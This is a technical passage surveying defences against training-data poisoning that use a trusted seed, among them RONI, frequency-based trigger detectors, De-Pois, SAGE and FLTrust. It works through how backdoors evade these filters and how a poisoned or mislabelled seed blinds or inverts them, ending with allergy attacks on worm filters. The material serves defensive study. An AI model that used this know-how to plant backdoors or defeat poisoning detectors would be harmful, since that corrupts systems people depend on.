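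The attacks in these results ignored the filter, choosing the most damaging points without trying to keep them near the legitimate data. Koh and colleagues later showed how much more damage an attacker can do by planning around a filter. Even simple label flips were harder to catch than these points. On Spambase, they raised the error to 18.0%, and the filter reduced it only to 14.9%. A flipped email is a real email with the wrong label, so it tends to lie closer to the legitimate points than an artificial one does.

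### Effect on accuracy

Distance measures how unusual a point is, which is only a proxy for how much harm it does. *Reject On Negative Impact* (RONI) is meant to measure the harm directly. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes and showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make it useless. The attacker can send spam full of words that ordinary emails use, and after retraining on it, the filter starts to block ordinary emails.

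To score a suspicious message $z$, RONI trains models with and without it and compares their accuracy on trusted messages. Let $T_1,\dots,T_m$ be small training sets and $A(T)$ the accuracy on the trusted messages of a model trained on $T$. The score is the average change:

$$\Delta(z)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[A(T_i\cup\{z\})-A(T_i)\big].$$

RONI rejects the message if accuracy falls by more than a threshold. According to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), the threshold comes from the average negative impact of the examples in the training set. An odd but harmless email can therefore pass, although a distance filter might reject it.

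*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) recounts that RONI completely blocked the *dictionary attack*, which fills spam with a large vocabulary of words. *Focused attacks*, which aim to stop one particular email from reaching its recipient, remained hard to detect. The paper attributes this to the attacker's extra knowledge. RONI's score is probably also part of the problem, because blocking one email barely changes average accuracy and that email is unlikely to be among the trusted messages. A targeted variant, tRONI, measures the effect on the target alone, but the defender must know the target.

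Detectors may also miss poison that works only in bulk. If 50 poisoned emails together lower accuracy by 5 percentage points, each contributes 0.1 points on average. With 200 trusted emails, a single model's accuracy can change only in steps of 0.5 points, so the effect of one poisoned email may not show up. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* warns that such poison may evade both RONI and tRONI.

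The method is also slow, because it trains new models for every point it examines. Checking all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with five training sets per image, would require training 250,000 models with the examined image added. At one minute each, that would take about 174 days on one machine. The method takes less time with SpamBayes, which trains quickly, but Paudice and colleagues consider it impractical for many applications. They also say it can overfit when the dataset is small relative to its number of features.

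### Detectors trained on the seed

A trusted sample contains no examples of poison, so a defender training a classifier to recognise poison has to create some. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) do this for images in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. Colours in a natural photo mostly change gradually, so low frequencies dominate. A pasted patch or a blended second image adds abrupt changes, which appear as high frequencies even when a person can't see the trigger.

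One detector starts with clean images and makes an altered copy of each by adding a random block, noise, a shadow or a faint second image. A mathematical transform, also used in JPEG compression, converts every image into its frequencies. A neural network then learns to separate the clean images from the altered ones, without any real triggers in its training data.

The detector caught an average of 98.5% of images with real triggers across three datasets. Its lowest rate on CIFAR-10 was 90.5%, against BadNets, where the same kind of network trained on pixels caught only 1.4%. Half of each test set was clean, so the reported accuracy implies false alarm rates of about 2% on CIFAR-10, 12% on German traffic signs and 1% on photos of faces. If 1% of the images were poisoned, a 12% false alarm rate would mean discarding about 12 legitimate images for every poisoned one.

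Even with a clean seed, a detector that learns from made-up poison depends on that poison resembling the real attack. Zeng and colleagues also built smooth triggers with no high-frequency traces. They had to retrain the detector on such a trigger before it worked, and it then reached an accuracy of 82%.

De-Pois avoids imitation poison and models only the clean data. It needs a larger seed than most detectors, by default 20% of the training set. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, build it in three steps:

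1. Train a *generative adversarial network* on the seed. One network makes up examples while another learns to tell them from real ones, and the competition makes the fakes more realistic. A further model checks that the fakes match their labels. Add fakes to the seed until the combined set is as large as the original training data.
2. Train a second adversarial pair on the combined set. Its discriminator, the network that judges examples, becomes the detector and gives higher scores to examples that resemble clean data.
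3. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores on the combined set, and remove any untrusted point that scores below $\mu - 1.96\sigma$.

On CIFAR-10, $\mu$ was −0.573 and $\sigma$ was 0.211, which puts the cut-off at −0.986. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.5% of legitimate points should fall below it.

Chen and colleagues report that De-Pois averages above 90% on both accuracy and F1 (an average of precision and recall), but these measures can make a weak detector look good. With 20 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, a filter that removes nothing has an accuracy of 83.3%, and an F1 of 90.9% if legitimate points count as the positive class. De-Pois scored almost the same on a house-price dataset with that much poison, with an accuracy of 83.8% and an F1 of 91.0%.

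The paper doesn't state which class it counts as positive, but the results for three of its four main attacks make much more sense if it is the legitimate points. On that reading, De-Pois caught only about 13% of the poison in the house prices, about half in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, and about 80% of flipped labels in a small two-class dataset. DUTI, an older method that uses trusted examples to find suspicious labels for an expert to check, was more accurate on the house prices, at 88.6%. *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (2022) later presented attacks meant to defeat De-Pois.

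### Comparing with confirmed poison

A detector given only clean data has to treat anything unfamiliar as suspect. *SAGE* also gives its detector a few examples that someone has confirmed to be poisoned. Its standard trusted sample for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A classifier trained on so few images would overfit, so the method doesn't fit any parameters to them.

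SAGE instead trains a feature network on CIFAR-100, a separate set of photos in 100 classes. At each training step, 200 images keep their labels and serve as references. The network predicts the labels of 600 other images from their similarity to the references, and training adjusts the network to improve these predictions. This brings the features of images in the same class closer together. SAGE then freezes the network and uses the same prediction rule to detect poison, with the seed as the references.

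Let $z_i$ be the features of image $i$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if seed image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score is

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}\exp\!\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}\exp\!\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)},$$

where $G$ is the seed, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity (1 for features that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones), and $\tau$ controls how strongly the nearest references dominate. SAGE removes an image if $\hat g_i \ge 0.5$, which means that the poisoned references carry at least half of the total weight.

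An image equally similar to all 22 references scores 2/22, or 0.09, and stays in the data. If an image instead has similarity $s$ to every clean reference and $s+\delta$ to both poisoned ones, SAGE removes it when $2e^{\tau\delta}\ge 20$, or $\delta \ge \ln(10)/\tau$. The paper's appendix reports two values of $\tau$ for what appears to be the same network, 13.0 and 3.5. The required gap $\delta$ is 0.18 or 0.65 respectively, so it is unclear how strict the rule was in practice.

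*SAGE* first tests its method against three clean-label attacks that use no trigger and aim to get one test image misclassified. Each attack adds 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, a contamination rate of 1%. Across three perturbation sizes, the method found at least 480 of them on average and removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the data. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were legitimate, which amounts to at most about 1% of all legitimate images.

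The table compares SAGE with two filters that use no seed, at the middle perturbation size. The EPIC filter drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest during training. The percentages in the first column are the attack's success rates without a filter, over 20 trials.

| Attack | Filter | Poison found, of 500 | Legitimate images removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (25%) | SAGE | 497 | 272 | 0% |
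| | Deep k-NN | 85 | 188 | 10% |
| | EPIC | 454 | 8,736 | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope (100%) | SAGE | 496 | 336 | 0% |
| | Deep k-NN | 176 | 188 | 0% |
| | EPIC | 481 | 8,756 | 15% |
| Gradient matching (95%) | SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% |
| | Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% |
| | EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% |

EPIC was an inverted detector against gradient matching. It removed 12% of the poison and 41% of the legitimate images, which raised the contamination rate from 1% to about 1.5%. The attack still mostly failed, so attack success alone is a poor measure of how well a filter detects poison.

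In the gradient-matching test, deep k-NN removed only 225 images, 39 of them poisoned, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10% and ordinary accuracy from 94.9% to 90.1%. Removing less than half a percent of the data seems unlikely to explain either change. The filtered and unfiltered runs may also have been trained differently, so the counts of removed images are better evidence of how well the filter works.

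By those counts, SAGE did far better than the other filters, but it also had information they lacked. Its two poisoned references came from the class whose images the attacker had altered, which reveals which class to search. At a contamination rate of 1%, a defender who inspected images at random would need to check about 200 on average to find two poisoned ones, even with perfect inspection. Assembling the seed of 22 may therefore require inspecting many more images than it contains.

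Backdoors were harder. *SAGE* tests four clean-label backdoors that poison 10% of one class, again 1% of the dataset. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after filtering:

| Backdoor | No filter | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
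| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

FLARE, a filter that clusters examples using activations from all of a network's hidden layers, looks best here, but it discarded so much data that ordinary accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. SAGE kept accuracy above 92%. It was clearly better than activation clustering and SPECTRE on the three Wicked attacks, but worse than both on Narcissus. An attack success rate of 46% is still a serious vulnerability, since an attacker who can try a few images will probably succeed with one.

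On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images and removed 61 legitimate ones. Attack success fell from 30% to 10%, the best result of the filters tested. If each rate again comes from 20 trials, successes fell from six to two, which could easily be chance. The recall of about half is more reliable, and it is far below the 96% or more on CIFAR-10.

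None of these attackers knew about SAGE. One who did could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, so that two confirmed examples no longer represent the rest. *SAGE* calls this the most basic threat to the method and leaves testing it to future work. The feature network was trained on ordinary photos, so it may not suit medical images or text.

### Size and coverage

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the class balance of the clean examples mattered more than their number. When the clean examples were balanced across classes, SAGE needed only two confirmed poisoned images to find most of the others, and it removed about 180 to 220 legitimate images. When they were chosen at random, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisoned images for similar recall and removed about 1,500 to 2,200 legitimate ones. The paper's main results for the same three attacks imply that SAGE removed 347 to 506 legitimate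 images with a balanced seed, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Even compared with those higher figures, the unbalanced seed led SAGE to remove at least about three times as many legitimate images.

The scoring rule may explain this. When a defender draws 20 clean images at random from ten equal classes, any given class has a 12% chance of being left out. If the attacker altered the missing class, the only images of that class in the seed are poisoned. SAGE will then remove legitimate photos of the class because they resemble the poisoned references more than the clean ones.

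A detector that uses only clean data can make this mistake about any group missing from the seed. Suppose 2% of the legitimate data belong to a minority that looks different from the rest, and the seed has no examples of it. The detector rejects 1% of the majority and all of the minority. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the legitimate data and has a false alarm rate $f_g$, the overall rate is

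$$f=\sum_g p_g f_g = 0.98\times 1\% + 0.02\times 100\% = 2.98\%.$$

The filter has removed the minority from the training data, even though its overall false alarm rate is only 3%. Making the trusted sample ten times larger doesn't help if the new examples also come from the majority. Adding one example from the minority may not be enough either. A detector that uses the distance to the fifth nearest trusted point will accept a minority example only if at least five trusted examples are close to it.

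Including confirmed poison in the trusted sample changes how a detector treats unfamiliar points. SAGE keeps an image that resembles nothing in its seed, because the clean references outnumber the poisoned ones. This protects a legitimate minority unless it resembles the confirmed poison. But SAGE will also keep poison from a second, unrelated attack.

A clean reference can fail badly when it comes from the wrong data. Zeng and colleagues trained the frequency detector on CIFAR-10, which has no traffic signs, then tested it on German traffic signs. It caught at least 96% of every kind of trigger, but the reported accuracy implies that it also rejected about 63% of the legitimate signs. Adapting it with 100 clean traffic signs reduced the false alarm rate to about 17%, but detection of triggers that blend a second image into the picture fell from 96% to 46%.

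*SAGE* lists this detector among those that need only 100 clean examples, but that figure covers only the adaptation step. The detector was first trained on all 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images. A defender may be able to get a set that large from a public source, but it must also be clean.

Chen and colleagues tested missing classes more directly by building seeds for De-Pois from between five and ten of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its accuracy, recall and F1 all fell as they left out more classes. They do not report false alarms separately for minorities within a class, such as ordinary emails written in an unusual dialect, and neither do Zeng and colleagues, Paudice and colleagues or *SAGE*. Harm to such groups is a reasonable inference from the results on classes, but its size is unknown.

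A defender can balance a seed only across groups they know about. Class labels are the easiest to use, but a dataset with many classes requires many clean images. Two per class means 20 images for CIFAR-10 and 400 for Tiny ImageNet. A seed can also become outdated if legitimate data change. For example, new kinds of legitimate email will look unusual compared with a seed collected last year.

A tiny seed can't reliably set a strict threshold, however well it covers the classes. If the threshold is the highest score among $m$ trusted points of a class, and new legitimate points score like the trusted ones, the average false alarm rate is $1/(m+1)$. This is about 1% with 100 trusted points and 4.8% with 20. The rate for a particular seed can differ a lot from the average. With 100 trusted points, it exceeds 3% for about one seed in 20.

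Detectors that learn a model of clean data need an even larger trusted sample. When Chen and colleagues cut the trusted sample for one such detector, De-Pois, from 5% to 0.5% of the training set, its average accuracy and F1 fell from about 90% to 70%. On CIFAR-10, those samples would be 2,500 and 250 images.

### Why not just train on the seed?

If the defender already has data they trust, it seems simpler to train the model on that and discard everything else. Whether this works depends mainly on the size of the seed compared with what the task requires. In some of the published experiments, the objection is correct:

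| Experiment | Trusted examples | Training set to filter | Could the seed replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paudice and colleagues, emails | 200 | 200, plus poison | Yes |
| Paudice and colleagues, digits | 800 | 800, plus poison | Yes |
| De-Pois, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 50,000 | Perhaps, with lower accuracy |
| SAGE, CIFAR-10 | 22 | 50,000 | No |

For the digits, Paudice and colleagues report an error of 3.7% for a model trained on 800 clean images. Their seed also had 800 clean images from the same source, so a model trained on it should do about equally well. A model trained on the poisoned set after filtering had an error of 7.0%, so the defender would have done better to train on the seed alone. For the emails, the two approaches would have been about equal. The filter could still be useful because the same seed could be used to filter much larger batches later, but the experiments don't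 test that case.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the answer changes with the number of features. For the mean of data with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions, the average of $m$ trusted points has an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$. This equals the robust methods' limit of about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ at contamination rate $\varepsilon$, ignoring its constant, when

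$$m=\frac{d}{\varepsilon}.$$

At a contamination rate of 1%, this gives 100 trusted points for one feature and 100,000 for 1,000 features. The untrusted data are worth using despite the poison only if the seed is smaller than this, because a larger seed gives a better estimate on its own. At 10% contamination, the break-even sizes fall to 10 and 10,000. A neural network isn't an average, so these figures are only a guide to the trend. A defender can test this more directly by training on part of the seed and measuring accuracy on the rest.

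In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) start from a case where the objection fails: they assume that the trusted data are too few to train an accurate model, while the untrusted data come from the web in huge quantities. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, was trained on about 400 million pairs, far too many to replace with hand-checked examples. They cite an attack that succeeded by poisoning only 400 of those pairs.

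One method uses the trusted data to repair the model instead of filtering the training set. It first trains the model on all the data, including the poison, and keeps a frozen copy. It then changes the model so that its internal representations differ as much as possible from the copy's while it stays accurate on the trusted data. This is meant to remove the backdoor, which the model doesn't need for accuracy on the trusted data. The method worked against all six attacks tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. It needed trusted data equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% of ImageNet (around 32,000 images).

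Repairing the model discards no training examples, so a gap in the trusted sample can't remove a minority group from the data. But repair preserves accuracy only on what the trusted sample covers, so the model may become less accurate on a rare group that the sample is missing.

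## How a poisoned seed reverses the detector

A detector with a trusted seed accepts whatever resembles the seed, so an attacker who gets poisoned points into the seed can expect it to accept similar poison elsewhere. The detector need not start rejecting legitimate points, because the seed usually still contains plenty of them. In most designs, contamination therefore causes the detector to miss poison long before it causes it to reject legitimate data. Whether the detector ever reverses, accepting poison and rejecting legitimate points, depends on how much of the seed is poisoned and how the detector uses the seed.

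### A seed of 20 points

In the earlier one-dimensional example, legitimate points are centred on 0 and poisoned points on 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. The defender has a seed of 20 points that they believe to be clean, but $k$ of them are poisoned. The illustrative rates below are based on expected values, so the rates for any particular seed would differ somewhat.

Suppose the detector estimates both the mean and the standard deviation from the seed and flags any point more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. With $p=k/20$, the estimates are

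$$m = 6p, \qquad s=\sqrt{1+36\,p(1-p)}.$$

One poisoned seed point moves the upper cut-off from 3 to 5.24, which lets about 22% of the poison pass. Two poisoned points move it to 6.78, which lets about 78% pass. The filter without a seed had the same cut-offs at contamination rates of 5% and 10%, so a seed as contaminated as the training set gives no added protection.

The detector still accepts legitimate points at this stage, because the interval has stretched in both directions. With two poisoned seed points, the lower cut-off is −5.58. The interval starts to exclude legitimate points only when the seed contains so few of them that the estimated spread shrinks again around the poison. The detector flags about 22% of legitimate points at $k=18$, 78% at $k=19$ and over 99% at $k=20$. Technically, it is inverted from $k=11$, when its false alarm rate first exceeds its detection rate, but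 both rates stay below 0.2% until $k=17$, so in practice it still flags almost nothing.

Moving the poison further away changes these limits only a little. With a threshold of 3, masking lets even very distant poison pass once its share $p$ of the seed exceeds 10%. At that distance, the legitimate points lie about $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ estimated standard deviations from the mean, so the detector rejects them only once $p$ exceeds 90%.

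If the defender already knows the standard deviation, the detector estimates only the mean and accepts everything within 3 of it. Poisoned seed points then shift this fixed-width interval towards the poison instead of stretching it. At $k=5$ the detector still flags 93% of the poison, but it also flags 7% of the legitimate points. Both rates are 50% at $k=10$, and at $k=15$ the detector flags 7% of the poison and 93% of the legitimate points. It tolerates a few poisoned seed points far better than the previous detector, but it becomes inverted as soon as they are in the majority.

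The detector never excludes almost all of both groups, because they are only 6 apart, the same as the width of the interval. If the poison were centred on 12 and made up half the seed, the interval would run from 3 to 9 and exclude almost all of both.

The third detector accepts a point if it lies within 1 of the nearest seed point. With a single poisoned seed point at 6, it accepts 68% of the poison. It still accepts more than 99% of legitimate points, because they lie within 1 of at least one of the other 19 seed points. Adding a point to the seed can only enlarge the region that this detector accepts, so it can't cause a new false alarm. Replacing legitimate seed points shrinks the legitimate part of the region, but slowly. Even at $k=19$, the detector accepts 68% of the legitimate data if the one remaining legitimate seed point lies at 0.

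The table shows the share of poisoned points flagged, then the share of legitimate points flagged. For the third detector, each group's seed points are at the positions expected for a sample of that size.

| Poisoned seed points, of 20 | Mean and spread estimated | Mean estimated, width fixed | Nearest seed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% / 0.3% | 99.9% / 0.3% | 99.9% / 0.4% |
| 1 | 78% / 0% | 99.7% / 0.4% | 32% / 0.4% |
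| 2 | 22% / 0% | 99.2% / 0.8% | 12% / 0.5% |
| 10 | 0% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 1% / 1% |
| 15 | 0% / 0% | 7% / 93% | 0.6% / 3% |
| 18 | 0% / 22% | 0.8% / 99.2% | 0.5% / 12% |
| 19 | 0% / 78% | 0.4% / 99.7% | 0.4% / 32% |
| 20 | 0.3% / 99.9% | 0.3% / 99.9% | 0.4% / 99.9% |

If the detector uses the fifth nearest seed point, as Paudice and colleagues do, an attacker needs five poisoned seed points instead of one.

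A defender is unlikely to land in the lower half of the table by chance. If they draw 20 points at random from data with a contamination rate of 1%, and their checks miss all the poison, the seed has an 18% chance of containing at least one poisoned point, but the chance that most of it is poisoned is far below one in a trillion. Accidental contamination therefore produces a blind detector rather than a reversed one. A seed will be mostly poisoned only if the attacker influences which points go into it or the defender's selection method favours poison.

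*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested automated methods for picking a clean subset out of a poisoned dataset. One method reconstructs a typical image of each class from a model trained on all the data, then picks the images closest to it. When a backdoor called Narcissus had poisoned 10% of the dog photos in CIFAR-10, all 100 dog photos that this method picked as clean were poisoned. A likely reason is that the model had learned the trigger as part of what a dog looks like, so the reconstructed dog contained it.

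Even that seed would not necessarily reverse a detector. Narcissus changes each photo only slightly, so the poisoned dog photos are probably close to ordinary ones by most measures of distance, and a distance filter would accept both. To reject the ordinary photos while accepting the poisoned ones, a detector would have to be sensitive enough to tell them apart.

### Exchanged marks

Some seeds contain both clean and poisoned examples, and there an exact inversion is possible. SAGE, for instance, compares each image with a seed in which every image $j$ has a mark $g_j$, 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean. Write $w_{ij}=\exp(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j))$ for the weight of seed image $j$ in the score of image $i$. Now exchange all the marks, so that $g_j$ becomes $1-g_j$. The new score is

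$$\hat g_i'=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}(1-g_j)}{\sum_j w_{ij}}=1-\hat g_i.$$

SAGE removes an image when its score is at least 0.5. After the exchange, it reverses its decision on every image except exact ties and the seed images, so the detection rate $d$ becomes $1-d$ and the false alarm rate $f$ becomes $1-f$. This result is derived from the formula, not taken from a reported experiment. *SAGE* assumes that the images marked clean are clean, and leaves tests with a contaminated clean set to future work.

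Exchanging the "poisoned" and "legitimate" marks does more harm when the detector is more accurate. Against feature collision at the middle perturbation size, SAGE removed 497 of the 500 poisoned images and 272 legitimate ones. With the marks exchanged, it would keep only those 769 images and remove the other 98% or so of the dataset. The poisoned share would rise from 1% before filtering to 65% after.

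An attacker would find it hard to reverse every mark in the seed, but a programmer who misreads which number means "clean" could do it in one line of code. An attacker is more likely to get a few poisoned images past inspection, so that they enter the seed marked clean. The failure is then different, because changing a mark from 1 (poisoned) to 0 (clean) lowers the score of every image. This can hide poison but can't cause a false alarm.

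A small number of such errors is enough. Suppose SAGE has its standard 20 images marked clean and 2 marked poisoned, but $h$ of the 20 are really poisoned. Suppose also that a poisoned training image has similarity $s$ to each genuinely clean reference and $s+\delta$ to each poisoned one, whatever its mark. Then SAGE removes the image only if

$$(2-h)\,e^{\tau\delta}\;\ge\;20-h.$$

$e^{\tau\delta}$ must be at least 10 when $h=0$ and at least 19 when $h=1$. When $h=2$, the left side is zero, so in this simplified case two mistakes among the 20 clean references are enough to stop SAGE from removing the image, however closely it resembles the confirmed poison. SAGE would still keep legitimate images that are about equally similar to all the references, since those score about 0.09.

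False alarms require the opposite mistake, a legitimate image marked as poisoned. That image raises the scores of similar images, and SAGE may then remove a whole group of them. A detector of this kind is therefore easiest to invert when its seed contains both this error and poisoned images marked as clean.

### Majority votes

A similar inversion can happen when the defender uses the seed to choose between candidate descriptions of the data, as in the semi-verified model of Charikar and colleagues. Suppose the untrusted data form two groups. Each seed point counts as a vote for the closer group, and the defender keeps the winning group and discards the other. If a share $v$ of the votes goes to the legitimate group, replacing every seed point with one from the other group changes that share to $1-v$, so the defender keeps the group they would have discarded. This result is also derived rather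 than tested in an experiment.

This method has no blind stage, unlike the detector that estimates a spread. With 20 seed points and well-separated groups, nine poisoned points do no harm, ten produce a tie, and eleven reverse the result completely. A vote is therefore a good choice against accidental contamination, but not against an attacker who can supply most of the seed.

The semi-verified model, however, may rely on very few verified points. In the earlier example, with one legitimate group and four poisoned ones of equal size, a single verified point was enough to identify the legitimate group. If that point had come from a poisoned group, the defender would have kept that group and discarded the other four. Discarding three of the four poisoned groups would give a detection rate of 75%, but the detector would still be inverted, because discarding all the legitimate data would give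 a false alarm rate of 100%. The contamination rate would rise from 80% to 100%.

Federated learning has a detector with a similar weakness. Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed *FLTrust* in 2021 for a server that combines changes to a model from many participants, some of whom may be attackers. The server trains on a small "root dataset" of its own, which gives it a direction of change $g_0$. It then weights each participant's change $g_i$ by how well the directions agree:

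$$\text{weight}_i=\max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i,g_0)\big).$$

If poison in the root dataset reversed $g_0$, everyone who had a positive weight would get zero, and participants who pulled the opposite way would get positive weights instead. To estimate roughly how much poison this takes, suppose the poisoned root examples pull in exactly the opposite direction to the legitimate ones, and each pulls $r$ times as hard. Then $g_0$ reverses when poison exceeds a share $1/(1+r)$ of the root dataset, which is 50% when the pulls are equal and 10% when $r=9$. In a real network the two pulls would rarely be exactly opposite, so poison would more often turn $g_0$ only part of the way and distort the weights without swapping them.

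### What happened to five defences

The most direct evidence on contaminated seeds also comes from the META-SIFT paper. Zeng, Pan and their co-authors tested five published defences with clean and contaminated seeds. Some of the team had helped build two of these defences, the frequency detector and I-BAU, so they were partly reporting failures of their own work.

Of these methods, only the frequency detector removes individual training points. It learns to separate clean images from artificially altered copies. MNTD examines whole models to identify those trained on poisoned data. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU try to repair a model by reconstructing the trigger, adding it to some seed images and retraining the model to ignore it. MW-Net weights training examples by how much they improve the model's performance on the seed.

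| Defence and dataset | Poisoned seed examples | Measure | Clean seed | Contaminated seed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images flagged | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% (random deletion) |
| MNTD, MNIST | 10 of 1,000 | AUC for telling poisoned models from clean ones | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% (guessing) |
| Neural Cleanse, traffic signs | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success (lower is better) | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% (no defence) |
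| I-BAU, traffic signs | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success (lower is better) | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% (no defence) |
| MW-Net, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 100 | Test accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% (no defence) |

The attack was BadNets in the first four rows and random flipping of 20% of labels in the last row. AUC is the chance that MNTD scores a randomly chosen poisoned model above a randomly chosen clean one.

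The abstract of *META-SIFT* summarises these results as a dramatic deterioration in performance with less than 1% poison in the seed, and *SAGE* repeats this for all five defences. But only I-BAU's seed had less than 1% poison. The frequency detector and MNTD had exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse 3% and MW-Net 20%. MW-Net looks fairly robust, since with a fifth of its seed mislabeled it was still about 12 points more accurate than a model with no defence.

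I-BAU was more fragile than Neural Cleanse, apparently because it adds the reconstructed trigger to fewer seed images. Seed images with the trigger and a correct label train the model to ignore the trigger, while poisoned images train the backdoor back in. With fewer correctly labeled trigger images, less poison can undo the repair.

A single poisoned image caused the fall from 99.95% to 3.11%. The paper doesn't explain why, but the detector probably learns to treat the attacker's patch as a sign of a clean image. It trains on examples of "clean" and "altered" images, and one of the clean examples now carries the patch. The altered examples are made artificially and look different from the patch, so they do little to correct the mistake.

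A detector is inverted if it flags a larger share of clean images than of poisoned ones. With a contaminated seed, this one flagged 3.11% of the poisoned images, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives the share of clean images it flagged. A low detection rate is not enough to show inversion, because a filter that flags nothing would score 0% without being inverted. Random deletion removes 50% of the poisoned images, but it also removes half of the clean ones. With a clean reference, the same type of detector flagged about 2% of clean images on CIFAR-10. If that rate stayed the same with the contaminated seed, the detector was still flagging poisoned images slightly more readily than clean ones, but if it rose above 3.11%, the detector was inverted, though only mildly.

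Other experiments in the paper used seeds drawn at random from the contaminated training data. The frequency detector was tested on five backdoors at a contamination rate of 5%, so a seed of 100 images would contain about five poisoned ones. It flagged between 0.23% and 53.4% of the poisoned images, compared with 89% to 100% when the seed was clean. The 0.23% result, for a trigger that changes only a few pixels, is the most likely inversion, because almost any realistic false alarm rate would be higher. But at a false alarm rate of 2%, filtering would raise the contamination rate only from 5% to about 5.1%.

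Against BadNets, the detector with a random seed still flagged 44.9% of the poison, far more than the 3.11% with one poisoned image in the other experiment. This is puzzling, because more poison in the seed should not help. The detector also did worse with a clean seed this time, at 89.3% instead of 99.95%, so the experiments must have differed in some other way. It seems well established that contamination is harmful, but the size of the drop probably depends on the setup and on which images get into the seed.

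Random seeds also hurt the two repair methods. With a random seed, Neural Cleanse left attack success at 59% to 71%, compared with 16% to 19% with a clean seed. I-BAU left it at 93% to 99%, about the same as no defence.

Only the MNTD test in the paper could have revealed an inversion, because AUC takes both kinds of error into account. An AUC near 0% would mean that MNTD consistently ranked clean models as more suspicious than poisoned ones. With random seeds from data that were 5% poisoned, its AUC was 47.3% against BadNets and 49.8% against Blended, a backdoor that mixes a faint second image into the picture. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so MNTD could no longer tell poisoned models from clean ones. The calculation with 20 points would suggest the same result for a seed that is still mostly clean, though MNTD judges models and not training points.

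### Attacks that make a filter reject legitimate data

Security researchers studied the other half of inversion, the rejection of legitimate data, in systems that block computer worms. These systems compare suspicious network traffic with ordinary traffic and automatically generate *signatures*, patterns that occur in the worm. A filter at the edge of the network then blocks traffic that matches them. The filter screens live traffic instead of training data, but like a detector for poisoned training data, it depends on examples that an attacker can influence.

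Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker could use an automatic signature generator to disrupt the service it protects. In an *allergy attack*, the attacker gets the system to generate signatures that match normal traffic, so the filter blocks legitimate users.

One remedy is to check each new signature against a collection of traffic known to be normal, and reject any that match too much of it. This collection has the same role as a trusted seed. Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, argue that this check is not enough when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They designed two attacks that the check can't stop and tested them on the signature generators Polygraph and Hamsa. The resulting signatures would block between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. So a detector can reject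 a great deal of legitimate data even when the trusted reference is clean.

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, explain one way in which this can happen. They assume that every example has the correct label, so all the worm samples really are worms. The attacker only chooses what else those samples contain. In one version of Polygraph, the score of a request is a product over the features $i$ that it contains:

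$$\text{score}=\prod_i \frac{P(i\mid \text{worm samples})}{P(i\mid \text{innocuous samples})}.$$

The detector raises a request's score for each feature that is more common in worms than in ordinary traffic. The attacker picks a set of features that all appear together in some legitimate requests, and puts a random part of the set into each worm. Each feature in the set then raises the score a little, so a legitimate request that has them all can score higher than a worm that has only some.

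For example, suppose there are ten such features, each worm contains three of them, and 5% of innocuous requests contain all ten. Each feature appears in 30% of worms and 5% of innocuous requests, so it multiplies the score by 6. An innocuous request with all ten features scores $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. If the features the worm needs to work occur together in one innocuous request in 10,000, they contribute a factor of 10,000. The worm then scores $6^3\times 10{,}000$, or about 2.2 million, which is 28 times lower than the innocuous request's score.

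What the filter does then depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Worms blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the worm's score | 100% | 5% | Works, but at the expense of one group of users |
| Between the two scores | 0% | 5% | Inverted |
| Above both scores | 0% | 0% | Blind |

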